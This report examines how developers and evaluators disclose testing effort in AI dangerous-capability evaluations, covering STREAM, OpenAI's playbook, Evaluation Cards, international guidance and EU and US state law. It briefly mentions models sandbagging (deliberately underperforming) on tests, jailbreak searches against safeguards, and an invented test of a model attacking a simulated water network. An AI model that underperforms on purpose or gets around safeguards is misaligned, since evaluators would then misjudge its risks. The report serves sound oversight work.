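Details of elicitation can help attackers. They can also be commercially valuable, because a harness that gets better work out of a model in a test may do the same in a product. Reed and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons developers leave these details out.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to omit sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The developer must say so in the system card and include a statement from the third party about the details.

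A third party's statement about testing effort is more useful if it confirms facts, such as that the reported hours match time sheets and the reported tokens match the logs, than if it only says that "the elicitation was rigorous". Readers can interpret those facts for themselves instead of relying on somebody else's judgement. A factual statement is also easier to make, because it doesn't require agreement on how much elicitation is enough. The value of either kind of statement still depends on the third party's independence and on how much time it had.

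A developer rarely needs to withhold effort figures. If an exact number would reveal the size of a team or the terms of a contract, the developer can give a range, such as 200 to 400 hours.

### How close developers came to STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, and no card met the other seven. No card gave full details of elicitation. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini card never met more than 5 of 19.

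These cards came out before STREAM, so the scores are a baseline, not a measure of adoption. They may also overstate how well the industry reports its tests, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already reported their chemical and biological tests in relative detail. Applying the criteria takes some judgement, so two analysts usually graded each test separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

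A year after STREAM appeared, OpenAI's Astra card still did not report the token budget or the number of attempts for its tests of advanced biological design. This is only one card, and other developers' reporting may differ.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators and hopes it will inform national and international standards. For tests of AI agents, the playbook recommends reporting the number of turns, tokens, and attempts or retries. It also recommends reporting the wall-clock time (the test's total duration), the cost of running the model and, where it applies, the expected cost per success. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the playbook recommends calling the result a lower bound.

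Software can record nearly everything on this list. The playbook has no separate item for person-hours. It recommends that evaluators who attack safeguards report the "budget or effort allowed", but they could do so with a token count alone, even if the attack depended mainly on three experts' ideas.

Turn and token counts are also hard to compare. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning with patients' electronic records, reports both for each run but warns that they mean different things in different harnesses. One turn may include many tool uses in one harness and about one in another. Token counts depend on how the computer service reports cached text, which it stores temporarily to avoid processing it again.

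Suppose an agent works for 100 turns, adding 1,000 tokens to the record each turn and rereading the whole record before each one. It adds only 100,000 tokens but reads nearly 5 million. If one evaluator counts only the new tokens and another counts all the tokens the model read, the effort they report for the same run will differ about 50-fold.

Evaluators can deal with this by saying how they counted. *CliniCARE-Bench* leaves cached text out of its token figure and gives a range where the correction is an estimate. It states where each figure came from and compares only runs that used the same accounting method. Cost in dollars is easier to understand, but it changes with prices, so evaluators should also give the date or the price per token.

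The playbook's budget items also cover the reported runs more fully than the earlier development work. An evaluator may spend ten times as many tokens adjusting the harness as running the final test. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, warns that reporting only a score can hide the development budget. It recommends plotting performance against budget, and that budget could be measured in hours of harness work as well as tokens.

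OpenAI followed its own advice unevenly in the Astra card three months later. The worst gaps were in the card's reporting on tests by Irregular and the other outside testers, the kind of evaluation the playbook addresses.

### Evaluation Cards and EvalCards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) wrote *Evaluation Cards* to make evaluation records easier for researchers and policymakers to compare. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Their framework includes the resources available for a test, what the test used in tokens, money or time, and the difference between planned and actual use.

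Comparing the planned testing with the testing completed would be especially useful after a null result. If evaluators planned 200 runs and completed 40, readers would want to know whether they ran out of money, lost access to the model or stopped because the early results looked good.

However, evaluators do not have to fill in every part of an Evaluation Card. Reuel and colleagues also built a public platform that fills in cards automatically from existing records. It omits some parts of the framework because requiring details that evaluators don't normally publish would discourage use. The platform shows readers what is missing but gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

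The platform holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, but few of them include basic details. The field for run limits was empty for every agent benchmark result, so a reader could not tell whether a failed agent had given up or reached a limit. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

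These figures probably exaggerate how much developers leave unreported. Many records come from public rankings and automatic converters, so a token limit that appears only in the text of a system card may be missing from the database. Most of the results are also for ordinary benchmarks, not tests of dangerous abilities. The platform could still improve reporting habits if evaluators' software automatically sent it the missing details. Reuel and colleagues are working to integrate the platform with Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and are in contact with government institutes in the United States and Britain.

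*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name, asks developers to list the languages, benchmarks, scoring methods and prompts they used, along with any outside risk assessments. Its sample cards have no entry for hours, tokens or cost. The cards are sensibly meant to be easy to write, but a developer could complete one without reporting how hard anyone had looked for problems.

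### Guidance from governments

In July, the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published advice for outside evaluators who run automated tests of what models can do. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

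*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends reporting the model's reasoning effort setting alongside the results. Evaluators should also document the number of trials, whether safeguards were on and any attempts to get past them. Each time they change a prompt or setting to improve performance, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

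Much of this advice is about keeping records, not publishing them. An evaluator could keep excellent notes on 30 rounds of elicitation and still publish a single score. But STREAM relies on a kind of checking that requires good records. The network wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, labelled with the model version and settings. An auditor could later use these logs to recount the runs and tokens.

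The network also recommends tuning prompts and settings on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. It is unclear from AISI's account of its two weeks of harness work whether the same tasks served both purposes. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by stating how they divided their tasks.

The network's document does not cover safeguard testing, trials with human participants or the special problems of testing agents. Readers most need to know the effort spent on these tests, because expert hours and long runs can change their results the most.

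Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote a broader post for the same network, titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* The minimum it lists is the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest, but not hours or budget. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. A public report could then give the hours spent searching for a jailbreak, while the developer received the jailbreak itself.

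American guidance was still in draft in 2026. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency, NIST, released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January. The draft is voluntary, covers only automated benchmarks, and has a section on analysing and reporting results. In February, NIST (2026) reported that the international network's preliminary consensus reflected much of this work. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and the network's July document still linked to the January version. In August, NIST (2026) opened a second evaluation draft, NIST AI 200-2, for comments until 6 October.

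### What none of the proposals requires

The table compares the four main proposals by kind of effort. It includes optional items, and every item in the Evaluation Cards column is optional.

| Kind of effort | McCaslin and colleagues: STREAM | OpenAI: playbook | Reuel and colleagues: Evaluation Cards | International network: best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Only as an example, for attacks on safeguards | No separate item | Time as a cost, not specifically person-hours | No |
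| Computing budget | Limits on tokens or time | Turns and tokens | Cost in tokens, limits on agent runs | Reasoning effort setting |
| Calendar time | Time to interpret results before release | Wall-clock time of the test | Time as a cost | No |
| Sample size | Number of questions and runs | Attempts and retries | Records of runs | Number of trials |
| Money | No | Cost of running the model, cost per success | Cost in money | No |
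| Access level | Model version and safeguards | Model, tools and safeguards | Whether the evaluator was the developer or an outsider | Model version, provider and safeguards |
| **Total budget** | **No** | **No** | **Planned and actual resources** | **No** |

None of the four proposed standards requires reporting person-hours for every test, a total budget that includes staff, or the number of days outside testers had the model. STREAM's time criterion covers only the period after the results are ready, and wall-clock time can refer to a single run. An evaluator could therefore report everything on OpenAI's list without revealing that it had only a few days to test the model.

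The gap exists because STREAM and the network's document mainly address automated tests, in which software does most of the visible work. But people still build the harness and read the transcripts, and the cases of o1 and GPT-5.4 show that this work can change a result substantially. The earlier Audit Cards template does include the testers' time and money.

Requiring teams to report hours would increase the temptation to pad them, and ISED warns that overly rigid reporting formats can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, and the same approach works for hours. Instead of asking how many hours the team worked, which invites padding, a standard could ask how many hours went into the harness, how many versions the team tried, and whether the last one still improved the score. Those questions are harder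 to answer impressively without doing useful work.

Graders can also reduce the temptation by giving credit for stating the hours, whatever the number is. A report of 20 hours would then earn the same mark for disclosure as a report of 2,000, and readers would decide separately whether either was enough. Readers may still prefer the larger number, but a sensible reader would look at what the hours produced, not just the total.

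### A sample effort disclosure

The following disclosure describes an invented test of a small AI model.

> The evaluators tested whether the model could take control of a simulated water company's network. The assumed attacker was a small criminal group with $1,000 to spend on running the model. The model failed in all 40 runs. The evaluators used the release version with its safeguards off, and could read its reasoning traces but not fine-tune it. Three security engineers worked 210 hours over 12 working days: 130 on the harness, 60 on reading transcripts and 20 on planning. The final two versions of the harness performed equally well. Each run had a limit of 50 million tokens, including text that the model reread. Three runs reached the limit, and none made progress after 20 million. The average run cost $25, and the whole test cost about $25,000, including staff and trial runs. With the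 same harness, a larger model already known to have this ability succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The developer had the results for five working days before it decided to release the model. The evaluators have withheld the design of the harness, but a government institute has inspected it and checked the hours and token counts against the evaluators' records.

This disclosure fills less than a page, and most of its figures come from time sheets, invoices and logs. If it took three hours to write, it would add about 1.4% to the 210 hours of work. Checking the records would take the institute longer, so a developer might reserve that step for tests that support an important safety decision.

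Reporting is a heavier burden for a small evaluator, who may not keep time sheets or be able to afford ten extra runs on a reference model. But an approximate answer, such as "one person, about 15 hours, ordinary access, no reference model", is still useful. McCaslin and colleagues designed their criteria to describe work a rigorous evaluator already does, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. ISED says expectations should be proportionate to the system's possible impact and risk.

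The network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. For reporting, the priority may depend on the result. A small evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can concentrate on showing that the success is genuine, while one who finds nothing should first report the hours spent, token limits, number of runs and access they had.

### Reading the same null result twice

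A developer could reduce the disclosure to one sentence: "Independent security experts tested the model extensively and found that it could not take over a simulated water company's network."

In this sentence, "extensively" could mean 210 hours or 10. A reader cannot tell whether the test was closer to the light test in the earlier example, which left a 26% chance that the ability existed, or the thorough one, which left a 4% chance. Also, no number of failed runs can establish "could not."

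A reader of the full disclosure can rule out several explanations for the failures other than the model's lack of ability. The safeguards were off, so they did not block the attack. The token limit was probably not the cause, since only three runs reached it and progress had stopped long before. The larger model's successes show that the network can be broken into and that the harness works, at least for a stronger model. The last change to the harness did not improve results, so a little more of the same work would probably not have helped.

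Other explanations remain possible. The evaluators could not fine-tune the model, so they have less evidence against deliberate underperformance. A very different harness might also succeed where theirs failed. Readers can weigh these possibilities, which they would not know to consider if they had only the one-sentence version.

The full disclosure also shows that the test does not support the conclusion the developer most wants to draw. After 40 failures in 40 independent runs, the model's success rate could be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence. At $25 a run, the criminal group's $1,000 would also pay for 40 runs. At a 7.2% success rate, the group would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

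When testers make only as many attempts as an attacker can afford, a test with no successes cannot rule out that the attacker would probably succeed, whatever the price of an attempt. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding in 40 attempts, testers would need about 1,140 runs without a success. Those runs would cost about $28,000, more than the entire original test.

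The evaluators may be able to strengthen the result with less effort. If the transcripts show that all 40 runs stopped at the same early step, the group's real chance of success is probably far lower than the evaluators can establish from the number of failures alone. If several runs stopped just short of the end, the group might need only a little luck to succeed. The sample disclosure omits how far the runs got, but the evaluators have already spent 60 hours reading the transcripts and could add this in a sentence.

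## What European and US state rules require

STREAM and the other templates are voluntary, so a developer can leave out anything it prefers not to report. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that cover safety testing of the most advanced AI models. Only the European rules cover the resources used for a test, and they require developers to describe those resources to a regulator, not to the public.

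### The EU Code and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in July 2025 that the Act is vague about how to do this.

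A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers who do not sign must show compliance by other means.

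### What evaluators must receive

Appendix 3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the standard for the evaluations that a developer must complete before it puts a model on the EU market. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests, do not have to meet that standard.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adjusting the computing budget, harness and tools, or by fine-tuning. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios, and the harnesses and tools they expect users to have.

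The Code rightly requires testers to match misuse actors, but it lets each developer decide how capable those actors are, so a developer can meet the requirement more easily by assuming weak ones. Its rules on protecting models from theft are more exact. They define non-state outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working full-time for three months put in about 5,000 hours. If the Code defined misuse actors in the same way, a regulator could compare that figure with the testers' hours, allowing for the testers' better access.

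Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluation teams need. Their members must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field would indicate this. The teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, word probabilities and reasoning traces, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need relevant information, such as past results, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Finally, they need enough staff, and enough engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

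The Code specifies only "adequate" amounts of most of these resources. For time, it gives the example of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The team has to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results in that period. The example is not a legal minimum, and a team that already has a working test may need less time, so Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra do not prove a breach. But if OpenAI relied on that test to meet the Code, it would have to argue that three days were appropriate for that risk and method.

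Appendix 3.5 also requires developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer. A developer can do without them if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the full process, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

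### What developers must tell the AI Office

Developers must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the market. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the model and its versions. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

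Measure 7.3 contains the main duty to report effort. A developer must describe how it ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also describe the access and other resources it gave to its own teams and to outside evaluators. Outside evaluators may send their part directly to the AI Office, which gives the Office a source other than the developer.

Appendix 3.5 counts time as a resource, so the description should cover calendar time as well as staff and computing. However, Measure 7.3 does not require figures. A developer could write that its testers had "sufficient staff and ample computing" and argue that it had complied. The measure covers the resources testers received, which may differ from what they used. An evaluator with 20 days of access may have spent half of them on other work.

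The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, such as transcripts of an agent's runs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can reveal a widespread fault. If 70% of failures are spurious, as METR estimated for o1, five random failures would include at least one spurious one 99.8% of the time. A fault that affects 5% of runs would show up in only 23% of random sets of five runs.

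Measure 7.4 requires developers to include any available reports from outside evaluators, or to justify having used none. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as reasoning traces becoming harder for people to read. Measure 7.6 requires the report to be updated if the developer's argument for safety weakens materially. Examples include giving the model more computing power for a task and a major improvement in evaluation methods, either of which can make an old null result unreliable. For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

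Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law demands them. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may delay the full report by up to 15 business days and send an interim one. The interim report must contain the argument for safety but need not include the description of resources. The Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion for up to three weeks before it receives any account of the effort behind it.

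### What developers must publish

Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and to give it to the AI Office on request. It does not mention time sheets, and a developer that did not count the hours during a test will be unable to provide them if asked years later.

Under Measure 10.2, developers must publish a summary of the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but need not include the testers' resources. CSET criticised the chapter for offering the public so little transparency.

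The table separates the three duties for each kind of effort.

| Kind of effort | Must developers provide it? | Must they report it to the AI Office? | Must they publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours and expertise | Yes, adequate staff with suitable qualifications | In a general description, without hours | No |
| Computing budget | Yes, adequate for long runs and repeats | In a general description, without token counts | No |
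| Calendar time | Yes, with 20 business days as an example | In a general description, without a number of days | No |
| Sample size | Large enough samples are one example of rigour | In an account of how they ran the test, plus five random samples | No |
| Money | Yes, an adequate engineering budget | In a general description, without a sum | No |
| Access level | Yes, adequate for the evaluation | Yes, in a description | No |

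If a developer ran the 210-hour test of the simulated water company's network under the Code, the AI Office would receive the results, the elicitation methods and some account of the engineers, their time and the computing they used. In its public summary, the developer could give just its conclusion that the cybersecurity risk was acceptable.

Outside evaluators could publish their own hours and budgets even if the developer's summary left such details out. The Code requires developers, with some exceptions, to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access for further testing after release. A developer normally cannot delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

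### Industry's objections during drafting

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, set out industry objections to the Code's second draft. It opposed giving outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It argued that this went far beyond current practice, in which companies let selected assessors use models under strict security and confidentiality rules. It called for the Code to recognise assessments made after release, including independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting weaknesses).

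Companies have good reason to worry about security, and the final text requires outside evaluators to protect confidential information. But if they tested models only after release, their findings could not influence the decision to release, and attackers would get access to the models at the same time as the evaluators.

The paper also opposed a commitment to spend a specific percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, warning that this would lock in current methods instead of encouraging better techniques and automation. This is a good argument against a quota, because a team that replaced 100 hours of manual testing with better software would seem to have reduced its effort. But it is not an argument against reporting hours, which a quota would at least have required developers to count.

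The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, still requires outside evaluation before release, and developers must still give outside evaluators time, engineering support and computing budgets. It requires "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive" access and no longer specifies a percentage of engineering hours. The paper had also objected to assessing every six months whether developers had adequate safety frameworks and followed them. The final text requires these assessments every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for concern. Industry got much of the flexibility it wanted, but the drafters also heard from civil society and independent experts, so this paper alone may not explain the changes.

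### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

In September 2026, the Commission's list named 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which said in 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Enforcement for models already on the market starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

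The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Such requests could be a simple way to obtain the testing hours and budgets that a Model Report leaves out.

The Commission has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit, and they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. A staff of 36 can probably read that many developers' reports but cannot repeat many of the tests. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy alone.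 The AI Office will therefore depend heavily on developers' accounts of how they tested, and figures on testing effort would make those accounts much easier to judge.

### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model below California's threshold falls outside the law, however capable it is, although a state department must review the definitions every year. The main testing provisions apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

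These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report.

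The law does not require developers to report hours, token budgets, testing days or access levels. The closest it comes is the word "extent", which it does not define. OpenAI's statement that four unnamed firms had looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra would probably meet the requirement. A developer could also comply by truthfully reporting that no outsiders took part, because the law does not require outside testing.

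A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, but they get no sign of information that the developer never included, such as the hours spent on testing.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An investigator could check a false claim of 500 testing hours against the company's records, but would find it much harder to prove that "extensive testing" was false. The rule should therefore make published figures more trustworthy, but it may give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer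 vague claims.

Effort reporting could become common in California without a change in the law. Developers' frameworks must describe how they approach using national and international standards and industry best practices. If one of those standards included testing hours, developers would have to explain their approach to it, but they would not have to adopt it in full.

An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's description of the amendments. The audits would have started in 2030 to give auditors time to prepare. The final law has no audit requirement.

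### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same computing and revenue thresholds in the New York, California and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the amended RAISE Act shares a core template with the other two. The New York law requires large developers to publish transparency reports and a framework describing how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it does not require an independent audit.

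The New York duties that the two law firms describe do not cover testing hours, budgets or access levels. The main differences from California are that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, must renew a registration every two years, and can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations. Faster incident reports help a regulator respond, but they do not show how hard the developer looked for the problem before release.

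### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted SB 315 as *Public Act 104-0538* in July 2026. Like the Californian law, it requires a framework that covers the use of third parties and the review of assessments before a developer releases a model. According to Latham & Watkins, large developers must also publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. That format would make it easy to compare effort across many reports, but the law does not require developers to state how much effort they spent on testing.

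Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. Large developers must register from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must name the people involved, describe the method and the information they reviewed, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain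 any material deviations from the law.

The report therefore has to disclose something about the effort behind the audit, but not the number of hours. It does not have to disclose the effort behind the developer's model tests. An auditor could confirm that a developer had assessed catastrophic risk as promised in its framework without asking whether the assessment took 10 hours or 1,000.

More specific promises would require auditors to examine safety testing more closely. If OpenAI includes its promise to match threat actors' resources in the framework it publishes under the Illinois law, an auditor will have to decide whether OpenAI kept that promise. It would be hard to decide without asking what resources OpenAI assumed the attackers had and what its own testers used. If a developer promised only "appropriate testing", an auditor would find it much harder to show that the developer had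 broken its promise.

The public will get a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will also get a redacted copy. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see it (DLA Piper, 2026). The EU's AI Office, by contrast, gets the full Model Report. DLA Piper also notes that a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", considers independent audits.

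### Small changes that would make effort visible

Adding a few words to each set of rules could make testing effort visible. The additions in the table set no minimum and leave developers free to choose their methods, so they avoid the main objection to a quota. The European addition would work only where the Code already requires a public summary. In Illinois, the annual audit would automatically cover the new figures, because auditors check compliance with the law.

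| Rules | When they apply | Tests, outside evaluators and audits | Hours, budget or access | Smallest change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluations before release, normally with outside evaluators; no state-style compliance audit | General description to the AI Office, nothing required in public | In Measure 10.2, after the assessment results, add "and the hours, days, computing and access behind them" |
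| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Public summary of assessments, results and outsiders' involvement; no audit | Not required | Add the same words after "the results of those assessments" |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Framework and transparency reports; no audit | Not required | Add the same words to the contents of the transparency report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Registration from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Public summary like California's, plus an annual compliance audit | Not required for model tests; the audit report must describe the auditor's methods and staff | Add the same words to the contents of the transparency report |
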